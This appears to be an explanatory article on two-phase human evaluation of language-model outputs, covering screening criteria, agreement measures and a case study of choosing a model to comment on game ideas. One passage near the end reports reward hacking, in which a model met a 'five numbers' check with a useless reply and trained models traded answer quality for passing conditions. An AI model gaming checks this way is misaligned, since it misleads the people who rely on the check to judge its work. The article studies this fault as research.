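# Two-phase human evaluation of language-model outputs

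## What a two-phase human evaluation is

A two-phase human evaluation is a method of judging text written by language models. In the first phase, people quickly check each text against a few pass-fail conditions, such as whether it has the requested format and covers everything it should. In the second phase, they carefully read the texts that passed and rate them for qualities that can't be judged quickly, such as whether the text shows an understanding of the material. Researchers use the method mainly to save time, because careful reading takes the most time in a human evaluation and a quick check is often enough to rule out a text, or even a whole model.

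### Why people still judge the text

A computer can mark some tasks, such as arithmetic or code that must pass tests. Open-ended text, such as a summary, a story or comments on a draft, has no single right answer, and two good responses may share hardly any words. The best-known older automatic metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, count the short word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person. Most datasets supply only one reference, according to *Text Generation*, a review of 257 papers by Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), so a sound answer in different words gets a low score. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) reviewed about twenty years of criticism of such metrics and concluded that human evaluation remained essential, though they found many problems with it too.

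A newer option is the model judge, a language model that researchers prompt to score other models' outputs. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 3,334 papers on text generation, used 70 hand-annotated papers to examine how closely such judges' scores track people's. The typical correlation was moderately high for overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the median was near or below 0.4 (1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly), and results varied widely between studies. The judges also matched people poorly on how useful a text was for its task. The papers date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may understate what judges built on newer, stronger models can do. They are still a reason to keep using people for the finer criteria, at least until someone has checked a particular judge on a particular criterion.

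### Outputs, raters, criteria and scales

Suppose a researcher wants a model that can comment on student essays under five headings: argument, evidence, structure, style and sources. She gives the same thirty essays to three models. Each reply to an essay is an output, so she has ninety. The people who judge the outputs are raters. They may be researchers, experienced teachers or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). Each quality they judge is a criterion. A rubric is the set of criteria with a written description of what earns each score.

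In a pass-fail check for completeness, the rubric might require at least one comment under each of the five headings. A rating scale has more than two possible scores. For specificity, a 1 might mean that the comments would fit any essay, and a 5 that every comment refers to a particular passage. Researchers often call this a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. The other common format is pairwise comparison, in which raters see two outputs and choose the better one.

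None of these formats dominates. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent papers that used human evaluation on long-form text, and found yes-or-no judgements in 26% of them, pairwise comparisons in 22%, Likert scales in 22% and other numeric scales in 21%. Likert scales used to be much more common. Becker and colleagues counted 22 papers with Likert scales and only 3 with yes-or-no questions in the literature from 2017 to 2023.

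### The procedure

A two-phase evaluation runs through five steps.

1. Collect the outputs. Every model gets the same prompts, and nobody edits the replies.
2. Screen them. Raters check each output against the pass-fail criteria. The share of a model's outputs that meet a criterion is the model's pass rate on that criterion.
3. Apply a rule for going forward. The rule might keep the model with the best pass rates, or every model above 90%, or every single output that passes all the checks. Researchers who fix the rule before they see the results have less room to favour a model they already like.
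4. Rate the surviving material in depth, with a detailed rubric and often with written comments.
5. Report both phases: the pass rates, the rule, how much the screening removed, the detailed ratings and how far the raters agreed.

Gehrmann and colleagues distinguished selecting the best model from finding out how good that model is, and criticized most evaluation for doing only the first. A two-phase design can do both. Screening narrows the set of candidates with little effort, and detailed rating then describes those that remain, including their faults.

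### Screening models or screening outputs

The rule in step 3 can screen whole models or single outputs, and the choice changes what the raters read. In the essay example, suppose 28 of model A's thirty outputs pass every check, compared with 12 of model B's and 9 of model C's. Under model-level screening, the researcher keeps A and drops B and C. All thirty of A's outputs go to the detailed rating, including the two that failed, and she learns nothing more about the twelve of B's outputs that passed. Under output-level screening, she keeps every output that passed, so the raters read 49 outputs from all three models and don't see A's two failures.

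Geheeb, Ivan and colleagues (2025), in *Diamonds in the rough*, screened whole models, choosing one of three to comment on video game ideas. Screening also saves work in evaluations with no human raters. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) first tested candidate model judges on about thirty entries from each dataset, then ran the 12 remaining models and 3 prompts on the full datasets.

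*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) screened individual outputs. Raters first saw a text without its source document and decided whether they could make sense of it. If they could not, they skipped the harder question of whether the source supported the text. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022), a study of the structure of long answers, used different people for the two phases. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid $0.50 an item, checked whether each question was clear and whether the answer addressed it. Linguistics undergraduates, paid $13 an hour, then analysed the structure of a subset of the question-answer pairs that the crowd workers had accepted.

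### What the screening saves

The saving is easy to calculate. Let M be the number of models, n the number of outputs from each, t1 the minutes a rater needs to screen one output and t2 the minutes a rater needs to rate one in depth. Rating everything in depth takes each rater

M × n × t2 minutes.

If K models survive a model-level screening, the two phases together take

M × n × t1 + K × n × t2 minutes.

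In the essay example, suppose a check takes 2 minutes and a detailed rating takes 15. If there are three models with thirty outputs each, and only one passes the first phase, the two phases take each rater 3 × 30 × 2 + 1 × 30 × 15 = 630 minutes, or 10.5 hours. Rating every output in detail would take 3 × 30 × 15 = 1,350 minutes, or 22.5 hours. A second rater doubles both totals.

Setting the two expressions equal shows that model-level screening saves time only when t1 is less than t2 × (1 − K/M), which is 10 minutes per check in this example. If two of the three models went forward, the limit would fall to 5 minutes. For output-level screening, the second term becomes the number of outputs that pass, times t2. With 49 outputs passing, the total is 180 + 735 = 915 minutes. If 78 of the 90 had passed, the total would have been 1,350 minutes, the same as without screening. Output-level screening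 therefore saves little time when most outputs are good.

The 15 minutes are an assumption, and real ratings can take longer. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a protocol for finding factual errors in which one 300-word text took a rater 20 to 30 minutes and cost about US$30. At that price, rating ninety outputs costs $2,700 and rating thirty costs $900, which leaves $1,800 for screening. Experts' time is often a tighter limit than money. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) asked experts to compare several model responses side by side, and kept the questions short enough to answer in under 5 minutes per query because most participants could give less than half an hour in all.

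The formula leaves out some costs, such as writing two rubrics and training raters for each. It also assumes that nobody needs to know more about the material that screening removes, which is true only if the quick check and the slow rating tend to favour the same models.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

The usefulness of the ratings depends on their reliability and validity. Reliability is how likely another rater, or the same rater on another day, would be to make the same judgement. Validity is how well the judgement measures what the researchers claim it measures. A judgement can be reliable without being valid. For example, if every rater gives long comments a high score for specificity, their scores will agree closely but will measure length instead of specificity.

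Vague criteria damage an evaluation's validity before rating begins. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 165 papers, which found that researchers had not defined the criterion in 279 of 478 evaluation questions. The papers used "fluency" to refer to 15 different criteria.

Researchers usually estimate reliability from agreement, the extent to which raters give the same judgement to the same output. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of outputs on which the raters' judgements match. Suppose two raters check 30 outputs for completeness. They both pass the same 16, both fail another 8, and disagree on the other 6. They therefore agree on 24 of 30, or 80%.

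Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. One rater passed 20 outputs and the other 18. If their judgements had nothing to do with each other, they would both pass an output 20/30 × 18/30 = 40% of the time and both fail it 10/30 × 12/30 = 13% of the time, so chance alone would make them agree on about 53% of outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the form that *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, it is

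κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.57. The raters achieved a little over half of the agreement that was available beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means that the raters agreed less often than chance would predict.

The two measures differ just as widely in practice. When Mei and colleagues tested their own team on yes-or-no questions about research papers, the annotators matched the lead authors' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Verbal labels for kappa values are only conventions. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* lists one scale for Cohen's kappa, on which 0.57 is "weak", and another for Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, on which it is "moderate".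 Kappa can also be very low when nearly every output passes, even if the raters almost always agree. For such reasons some researchers report both figures, as in *Assessing human–nature connection*, a study of a tool for auditing wetlands, where the stated concern was that percentages overstate agreement and kappa understates it.

Krippendorff's alpha suits the second phase better. It works with any number of raters and, as *K-Alpha Calculator* explains, can take account of how far apart two scores are. On a five-step scale, a 4 against a 5 then counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, whereas basic kappa treats the two disagreements as equal. The formula is α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

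### How common human evaluation is, and what researchers report about it

Human evaluation has become less common. Yang and colleagues found it in 51% of text-generation papers in 2020 and 43% in 2025. Over the same years, the share of papers using model judges rose from almost zero to 46%, while the share using automatic metrics stayed at about 95%. Mei and colleagues, who left out machine translation, found a later and steeper drop in papers on long-form text, with people judging the outputs in 61% of papers in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025.

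The evidence is mixed on whether model judges are replacing human evaluators. After Yang and colleagues controlled for year, task and venue, papers that used a model judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to also include human evaluation. Some of the human work may now consist of checking the judges, but only 254 of the 679 papers that used a model judge compared its scores with human scores.

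Papers often omit details of their human evaluations. Of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read, 98% named their criteria, 85% gave the number of outputs, and 77% gave the number of raters. About half described the instructions to raters, and 46% reported agreement between raters. These percentages overstate how fully papers reported these details, because even a brief mention counted. The typical study had three raters and 170 outputs, and none of the 284 used a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size.

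For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 tasks from 2018 to 2025 in which people labelled or judged text. Researchers mentioned training the raters in 18.7% of the tasks and released their guidelines in 34.1%. They documented model evaluations less fully than dataset construction. Readers of a two-phase study need the instructions for both the screening and the detailed rating. Without them, a pass rate of 26 out of 30 for completeness could mean that 26 outputs had something useful under every heading, or only that the headings were there.

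## How a model was chosen to comment on game ideas

The 2025 study by Geheeb and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich covered a model-level screening from writing the test material to trying out the chosen model with users. The researchers wanted a language model that could read a rough idea for a video game and comment on it. The model had to run on a computer that a small studio or a hobbyist might own, because sending an unreleased idea to another company's servers raises worries about privacy and ownership. They picked three candidates that could run on their baseline machine, a gaming PC with 12 GB of graphics memory.

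The candidates were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The 8B and 7B give each model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the third by training a Llama 3.1 8B model further on text from its own, much larger R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. All three candidates date from 2024 or January 2025. Newer small models have long overtaken them, so in late 2026 the study is much more interesting for how the researchers chose a model than for which one they chose.

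### Ten aspects and thirty texts

The researchers used books on game design to draw up ten aspects that a good game concept should cover: player experience; theme; gameplay; place; unique features; story and narrative; goals, challenge and rewards; art direction; purpose; and opportunities and risks. Each aspect had a longer definition. Under gameplay, for example, a concept should have three to five verbs for what the player does and a description of a typical 30 seconds of play.

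GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the test material, starting with 15 game ideas. For four of them, the researchers asked only for a game idea. For five, they asked it to cover a set number of the ten aspects, from three to eight. For another three, they asked it to describe six or eight aspects in detail, and for the last three, all ten. GPT-4o then summarized each idea, which made 30 texts with very different amounts of detail.

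The thirty texts cover only fifteen ideas, which makes them weaker evidence, because a model that has trouble with the full version of an idea may well have trouble with the summary too. The texts may also have been easy to sort. For 11 of the 15 ideas, GPT-4o worked from the same list of aspects that the candidates later had to look for, and a text written to that list is probably easier to sort than a designer's own notes. The researchers noticed that GPT-4o favoured grand, high-concept games, often with parallel dimensions of space or time, which small studios may lack the means to build.

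Each model commented once on each text, giving 90 outputs. The researchers used the same prompt throughout, telling the model to act as an expert game development consultant and check whether each of the ten aspects was present or easy to infer. They also told it to end with suggestions and two to five other details that would improve the text, to avoid redundancy, and to stay within 1,000 words.

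### The first phase

Two researchers judged the outputs independently. Their question for the first phase was "Can this model provide structured and coherent feedback on game concepts?", and they broke it into three criteria:

- Format: the reply follows the requested structure and formatting.
- Completeness: the reply addresses all ten aspects.
- Clarity and coherence: the language is clear and the feedback makes sense as a whole.

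These are the numbers of outputs that met each criterion:

| Model | Format | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1/30 | 20/30 | 30/30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30/30 | 26/30 | 27/30 |

Llama and Qwen often looped, repeating the last sentence, the last paragraph or the entire reply until they reached the token limit, the maximum output length measured in words or pieces of words. The text usually stopped there in mid-sentence. They also often failed to arrange their comments under the ten aspects. DeepSeek never looped, but it left out at least one aspect in four outputs and put Chinese characters into English sentences in three. The description of the R1 models by DeepSeek's developer lists endless repetition and language mixing among the problems of R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. The stray Chinese characters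 look like a mild remnant of that language mixing.

Llama and Qwen have perfect scores for clarity, although many of their replies repeated themselves and then broke off. The raters evidently counted the looping only against format, and the Chinese characters against clarity. This avoids penalizing a model twice for one fault, but it also means that a model could score 30/30 for clarity even if a designer couldn't use all thirty replies as they stood.

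The researchers did not state a pass mark. They chose DeepSeek because it seemed the most promising model, and they used all thirty of its outputs in the second phase, including those that had failed on completeness or clarity.

### The second phase

In the detailed reading, the two researchers took open-ended notes and assessed the comments on four criteria. Comprehension was whether the model understood the game idea and found its relevant aspects. Specificity was whether the comments were tailored to that idea or would fit almost any game. Hallucination was how much unfounded content the model introduced. Feedback quality was how valuable and well reasoned the comments were from a game designer's point of view.

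Geheeb and colleagues reported the results in prose, without scores. The replies took two main forms, which were about equally common, and many replies mixed the two. In one form, the model summarized the idea aspect by aspect and then listed its suggestions. In the other, it made suggestions as it discussed each aspect. The first form tended towards summary and the second towards feedback, so a designer would have received noticeably different help depending on the form.

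The raters found that the model mostly kept to what the text contained, more easily with the full ideas than with the summaries. It sometimes presented speculation as fact, for instance by naming important locations that were not in the original, though these always suited the game's setting. The raters could not decide whether to call this hallucination, because they had asked for suggestions and a new location may have been a suggestion that the model did not label as one.

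Some of the model's replies were detailed and easy to act on, while others were brief and generic, and the completeness of the idea explained only part of the difference. When an idea lacked certain aspects, the model tended to give fuller suggestions on those. An idea that covered all ten usually got a shorter summary and a few hints. The researchers also remarked that the model understood some aspects better than others, but did not say which.

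Without counts, "some" is hard to interpret. It could mean that 25 of the 30 replies were specific, which would make the model a useful tool, or that 8 were, which would make it a poor one. Even a simple tally for each of the four criteria would have let a later study compare another model with this one.

Nobody read the other models' outputs in the same depth, so there was also no comparison for DeepSeek. The researchers wrote in their abstract that DeepSeek gave the most consistently useful feedback of the three models, but the first phase showed only that its replies were the most consistently well formed. The study did not test whether they were more useful than Qwen's, because the second phase left Qwen out.

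### The student pilot

The researchers then built DeepSeek into a small tool called SPARC. A user uploads a game concept as a text file, and on the baseline PC the comments appear one to two minutes later.

Ten students from six teams volunteered to try SPARC. They were developing games in a storytelling course and had written their first concepts but had not begun building. Because SPARC was on a private server, the researchers ran each team's file themselves, once, while the team watched. Each student then read the reply and filled in a questionnaire.

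The ten students generally rated the quality of the reply as above average and its helpfulness slightly lower. Two said they would work the suggestions into their game, while eight were interested in using such a tool again. Four wanted more depth, and three wanted to ask about one aspect at a time. One student called the reply "really good" but pointed out that the model had misread parts of the concept, such as the art style.

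The 20% is the better guide to the worth of the comments because it concerns suggestions the students had seen. The 80% partly reflects interest in the idea of such a tool, including improvements they hoped for. Geheeb and colleagues called the 20% modest but still an increase over a baseline of zero. That baseline favours the tool, because students also take up suggestions from teachers, classmates and other software, none of which the pilot measured. The ten answers also came from only six replies, as the researchers acknowledged, and the two students who planned to use the suggestions could have been teammates who had read the same one. One advantage of the pilot over both phases of the evaluation is that the people judging the comments had their own game to improve.

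### How much depended on format

DeepSeek won only because of the format criterion. If an output had to meet all three criteria, 23 to 26 of DeepSeek's would qualify, depending on how many of its three unclear outputs were also among its four incomplete ones, compared with at most one each from Llama and Qwen. Without the format criterion, all 30 of Qwen's outputs would qualify, compared with 23 to 26 of DeepSeek's and 20 of Llama's. The researchers wrote in their discussion that both losing models fell short on format and completeness, but in their table Qwen covered all ten aspects every time and DeepSeek did not.

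Much depends on what "the requested structure" was, and the published prompt contains little about structure. It contains no request for ten headings or a particular order. The researchers left the detailed definitions of the aspects out of the published version, and these may have included more about structure. The only printed instructions about form are to put suggestions at the end, avoid redundancy and keep to the word limit. A reply that discusses the aspects in flowing paragraphs follows all three, while one that repeats itself until it runs out of room plainly disobeys the instruction to avoid redundancy.

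The raters don't seem to have applied the prompt strictly to DeepSeek either. All thirty of its outputs passed, although in roughly half of them at least some of the suggestions appeared within the discussion of the aspects instead of at the end. In practice, the criterion was probably something like "arranged by aspect, and comes to an end". Both requirements are reasonable for such a tool, but they have little to do with each other. Because the table has one column for both, a reader can't tell how many of Qwen's 29 failures were loops and how many were badly organized replies. The distinction matters because the software around the model can cause a loop.

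Both raters had helped to define the ten aspects. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed or how they combined their judgements into the single set of figures in the table. It also doesn't mention hiding the models' names from them, though doing so might not have achieved much in the first phase, since a rater would soon have learned which outputs looped.

### Whether the settings caused the loops

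A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. Otherwise it draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are picked. A temperature of 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding.

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes how each repetition in a model's output makes the next one more probable. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely continuation, so it cannot escape the loop, and the text repeats until it reaches the token limit. This matches what the raters saw.

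Other users had also seen Llama 3.1 8B get stuck in loops. In *The model often enters infinite generation loops*, a 2024 discussion on the model's web page, sszymczyk posted a short puzzle about family relationships that made the model loop under greedy decoding. One reply recommended random sampling at a temperature of 0.6. But sszymczyk had counted only about a dozen loops in a test of 450 prompts, or roughly 3%, whereas in the game study Llama failed on format in 29 of 30 outputs. Those failures were not necessarily all loops, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the study's set-up may have been a cause.

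A comparison on mathematics problems strengthens the suspicion. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave models problems from an American high-school contest and counted a reasoning model's reply as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. At temperature 0, the same DeepSeek model that never looped on game ideas looped in 54% of its replies. Llama 3.1 8B, which looped more than the DeepSeek model in the game study, looped less here, even though 10 repeats were enough to count as a loop for models of its type. All the reasoning models looped less as the temperature rose. The tasks are very different, and most of the models looped more on harder problems, so the DeepSeek model might not have looped on game ideas at any temperature. Still, its tendency to loop clearly depends on the conditions. NVIDIA, which also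 offers the model, passes on DeepSeek's advice to set the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition.

Besides temperature, the prompt format is a possible cause. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show who is speaking and where each message ends. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, a model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers. Geheeb and colleagues ran all three models with the program Text Generation Inference, which accepts prompts in two ways. As Mistral AI's *Text Generation Inference* explains, one is a chat interface, and the other leaves the user to supply the right markers, including those that make the program stop. The researchers don't report which they used or the temperature.

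An otherwise good reply can be spoiled if the model doesn't stop when it should. In *Failing to stop with TabbyAPI/exllamav2 0.1.8*, a user describes a model that summarized a long text very well, then printed the word "assistant" instead of stopping and started over. Qwen, whose outputs covered all ten aspects every time, may have had a similar problem. If so, a few lines of code that cut each reply at the first repetition would have turned many of its failures into passes.

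All three models apparently ran in the same environment, and DeepSeek worked, so any explanation based on settings has to account for why they harmed only Llama and Qwen. Nothing published settles that. The researchers partly allowed for the possibility, writing that other prompts or set-ups might have improved the two losing models. They were looking for one model good enough for a prototype, so it made sense to take the one that already worked, but the table is much weaker evidence of what Llama and Qwen could do. Rerunning five of the texts at a recommended temperature, with the markers checked, would have taken some computer time and almost none of the raters' time.

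### The same group's next choice of model

The first author's next study took more care over one weakness of the first, which had collected only one reply to each text. In *LLMs are the Ideal Candidate for Mixed-Initiative Game Design Pillar Workflows*, Geheeb, Dyrda and colleagues (2026) built a tool for writing "design pillars", the few short principles that guide decisions about a game. To choose a model for it, they compared Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on six pillars from two games. Each model checked each pillar three times for four structural faults, such as an unclear intent or a title that didn't match the description, and rated the severity of any fault from 1 to 5. It then rewrote the pillar and checked its own rewrite three times.

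In all 18 checks of the original pillars, GPT-4o mini rated the title 3, clarity 4 and format 2, regardless of the pillar's content, and its ratings hardly changed after it rewrote the pillars. A single run on one pillar would not have revealed this, because the ratings would have looked like ordinary criticism. Gemini's ratings differed from pillar to pillar and were mostly stable across the three runs, and nearly all its warnings disappeared after its rewrites. The researchers chose Gemini, but the drop in warnings is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because Gemini was rating its own rewrites.

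The researchers then showed the tool, running Gemini, to four game developers. They had chosen Gemini based on its structural repairs, but the developers had mixed opinions of these. One preferred a rewritten pillar because it was more specific, but two found that repeated repairs diluted their ideas, and one of them compared each fix to "adding more water". The developers liked another function better, which rates how well a proposed feature fits the pillars, but the researchers had found no major difference between the two models on that function. The developers tried only Gemini, so it is unknown whether they would have preferred GPT-4o mini's repairs.

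## Judging format, completeness and clarity in the first phase

In the game-idea study, Geheeb and colleagues chose DeepSeek largely because of how two raters interpreted "format". Completeness and clarity are just as open to interpretation. A screening criterion works best as a yes-or-no question that a rater can answer quickly, and the rubric should specify how to score borderline cases before anyone sees an output.

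### Format

Format covers an output's headings and their order, its length, its language and its file type. The question for raters has to name the specific requirement. "Does the reply have a separate heading for each of the ten aspects?" leaves little to interpret, whereas "Does the reply follow the requested format?" leaves each rater to work out what the prompt requested. Raters need to judge separately whether the reply ends properly or is cut off.

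Some cases are still borderline, such as a line in bold instead of a proper heading, "Visual style" instead of "Art direction", or 1,010 words against a limit of 1,000. Deciding in advance how to judge these cases, and writing it in the rubric, matters more than which decision is made.

A program can decide most questions of format. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) built from 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, an exact number of bullet points or a ban on commas. Each of its 541 prompts contains at least one such instruction. In late 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts.

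Programs have trouble with borderline cases too. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks around it can make an exact-match check fail. They therefore scored every reply twice. The strict score used the reply as it stood. The loose score also accepted a reply if it passed after the program removed the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. Loose scoring avoids failing a reply for a harmless opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass a reply that breaks its word limit, if removing a line brings it within the limit. GPT-4's loose score was 79.3%, so extra formatting and opening or closing lines explained only about a tenth of its failures.

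### Whether a format check still separates models

IFEval no longer separates models well. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. They concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 instruction types, and wrote 58 new ones for a new benchmark, IFBench. One requires two statements for every question in the response. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, scored below 50% on IFBench. Grok 4.3 has the top score, 83.3%, in Artificial Analysis' current ranking, *IFBench Benchmark*.

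Following several such instructions at once is much harder. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, gave 14 models conversations containing one to three of the IFBench instructions. On average, the models met every instruction in 33.4% of tasks with one instruction, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48.4% across all tasks. The newest models were not among the 14 and may well do better, but strict rules of this kind clearly still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

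Few evaluations need a fixed ratio of statements to questions, though, and a more typical request is for JSON, a standard way of writing data as named fields. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including their own company's, on extracting information into JSON with prescribed fields. The ten highest-ranked models produced valid JSON with the right structure 96.5% to 99.3% of the time. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a similar test on web pages, GPT-5.6 reached 98.8% using a built-in JSON mode.

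Differences that small are a poor basis for choosing a model, because screening on them can drop the most accurate one. Of Singh and colleagues' top ten, GLM-4.7 had the lowest rate of valid JSON (96.5%) but the highest rate of responses that were correct in every field (50.8%). GPT-5 had the second-highest rate of valid JSON (98.3%) and the lowest rate of entirely correct responses (39.8%).

Small models can still fail often when the requirements are stricter. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) asked nine models for JSON with limits on features such as the length of each text field, and let them retry after a failure. Each run had three steps, so a perfect model would need three attempts. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts per run and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96.

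Strict format rules can also favour worse answers. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request and required the reply to contain exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check. Three model judges gave it an average of 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer without the condition. Among the leading models they tested, those that met more conditions tended to give worse answers. The researchers also trained small models, rewarding them only for meeting such conditions. The average share of conditions met rose from 27% to 45%, while the quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

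For an ordinary format, a screen is now mainly useful for catching faulty set-ups and weak small models. It should require only what the task needs. If nearly every model passes, the researcher has to choose between them by another criterion.

### Completeness

An output is complete if it contains all the required parts. The simplest way to judge this is to list the parts and ask about each one. InFoBench, an older benchmark described in *LIFT* (2026), splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements, an average of 4.5 per instruction. Judging a reply in the game-idea study this way would take ten questions, one for each aspect.

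The wording of those questions matters, because a reply can mention an aspect without giving the designer any information about it. Suppose one reply says "Art direction is an important part of this concept", and another says "The text describes a ruined city but doesn't mention an art style or colours". Both would pass the question "Does the reply refer to art direction?", but only the second would pass the stricter question "Does the reply make at least one claim about this game's art direction, even if only that the text leaves it out?"

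A program can count headings or search for the names of the aspects, so it can tell fairly well whether a reply mentions each one. Judging whether the reply actually discusses each one usually takes a reader. The raters in the game-idea study asked whether the reply addressed all ten aspects, and "addressed" could mean either.

An output can address every required part and still leave out what the reader needs. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested models on writing step-by-step instructions. One model's recipe for glazed nuts had the required eight steps but gave no cooking times and no instructions about the lid, so a cook would struggle to follow it. Whether the included parts are correct is easier to measure in JSON, where an answer key exists. In Singh and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 included 98.8% of the required fields but filled in only 79.8% of them correctly.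 Checking whether each claim is correct takes much longer than checking whether it is present, and belongs in the second phase.

Raters also need a rule for sentences that cover two aspects and for comments under the wrong heading, such as a comment on story under theme. It makes sense to accept both when judging coverage, since a misplaced comment is a fault of format. Raters should also record how many aspects each output covers. Outputs that cover nine of ten aspects and outputs that cover three both fail, and the researcher can't tell them apart without the count.

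### Clarity

An output is clear if its intended reader can follow it. The criterion in the game-idea study covered both language and logic, but an output can be sound in one and faulty in the other. Chang and colleagues describe a set of instructions in which two clearly worded steps contradict each other. The reader must cut a board into five pieces of equal size, and later put the largest piece on top and the smallest at the bottom.

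It is therefore better to ask two questions: "Can you tell what every sentence means after reading it once?" and "Does the reply contradict itself?" *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* includes a similar check for interpretability, which is whether a reader can make sense of a text on its own.

Borderline cases include spelling mistakes, technical terms and isolated foreign words, such as the Chinese characters in three of DeepSeek's replies. Under a lenient rubric, a reply containing any of these could pass if the reader can still work out what the sentence means. Whether a technical term is clear depends on the audience, since a crowd worker may not know what a game designer means by "core loop".

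A program can find symptoms of unclear text, such as characters from another script or a long repeated passage, but it can't tell whether the text makes sense. A model judge isn't a safe substitute for a reader either, because in Yang and colleagues' survey such judges' scores for fluency and coherence tracked people's scores only weakly. If time is short, the researcher should save it by having a program do most of the format checks, and still have people read for clarity.

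### One name for several criteria

The names of criteria can mislead readers even when the questions are carefully written. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 165 papers and found that "fluency" stood for 15 different criteria. Belz and others have since published QCET, a classification of 111 quality criteria. It sorts them partly by whether the rater judges the text on its own or against the input, a target text or some outside standard.

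The distinction especially affects completeness. In the game-idea study, a complete reply covered a fixed list of ten aspects. In a study of summaries, a complete text might include everything important from the source, so a pass rate of 87% would measure something different there.

Yang and colleagues used the QCET classification to compare the criteria in thousands of papers, because software that matched similar names tended to merge different criteria, such as factual correctness and factual consistency. They had a language model sort the names into QCET, to which they added six missing criteria. They gave the model only the names, not the papers' definitions, so it could recognize when different names meant the same criterion but not when papers used the same name for different criteria. Readers can distinguish those uses only by seeing the exact question that the raters answered, which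 is a good reason to publish it.

### Yes or no, or a score

A yes-or-no answer suits the first phase because the phase ends in a yes-or-no decision. A score from 1 to 5 would need a cut-off to produce that decision.

Simple labels may also help raters agree. In *How2Everything*, Chang and colleagues paid three people to list every critical failure in 200 sets of instructions, meaning any fault serious enough to stop a reader from reaching the goal. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.593 when the researchers compared only whether each person had found any critical failure, and 0.307 when they compared where each person had located the first one. Part of the gain arises because two people who find different faults in the same instructions count as agreeing under the simpler label. The comparison didn't include a rating scale, so it doesn't show that pass-fail judgements are more reliable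 than scores from 1 to 5.

Training seems to have mattered at least as much. In early pilots, alpha was only 0.273. Many raters treated any difference from the reference instructions as critical, while others missed obvious failures in well-written text. The researchers added examples that showed what counted as critical, and used a short test to choose the three people who understood this best.

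Yes-or-no questions don't guarantee agreement either. Xu and colleagues had three model judges answer such questions about tone, audience and similar requirements. Each pair of judges gave the same answer 94% to 96% of the time, but about 90% of the answers were "yes", so much of that agreement would have happened by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.53 and 0.64.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) scored 15 models on both exact and partial success. When the instruction was to write 50 words, a 48-word text failed the exact test but earned a partial score of about 0.96. Llama 3.1 405B followed 46% of the instructions exactly, but its average partial score was 75%, so many of its failures were partial successes. Raters can keep some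 of this information by using a third answer, "unsure", which sends the output to a second rater.

### Rules for going forward

Models can advance to the second phase by passing every criterion, by passing a set number of criteria, or by ranking among the best. The counts from the game-idea study show that the result depends heavily on which rule is used.

| Rule | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
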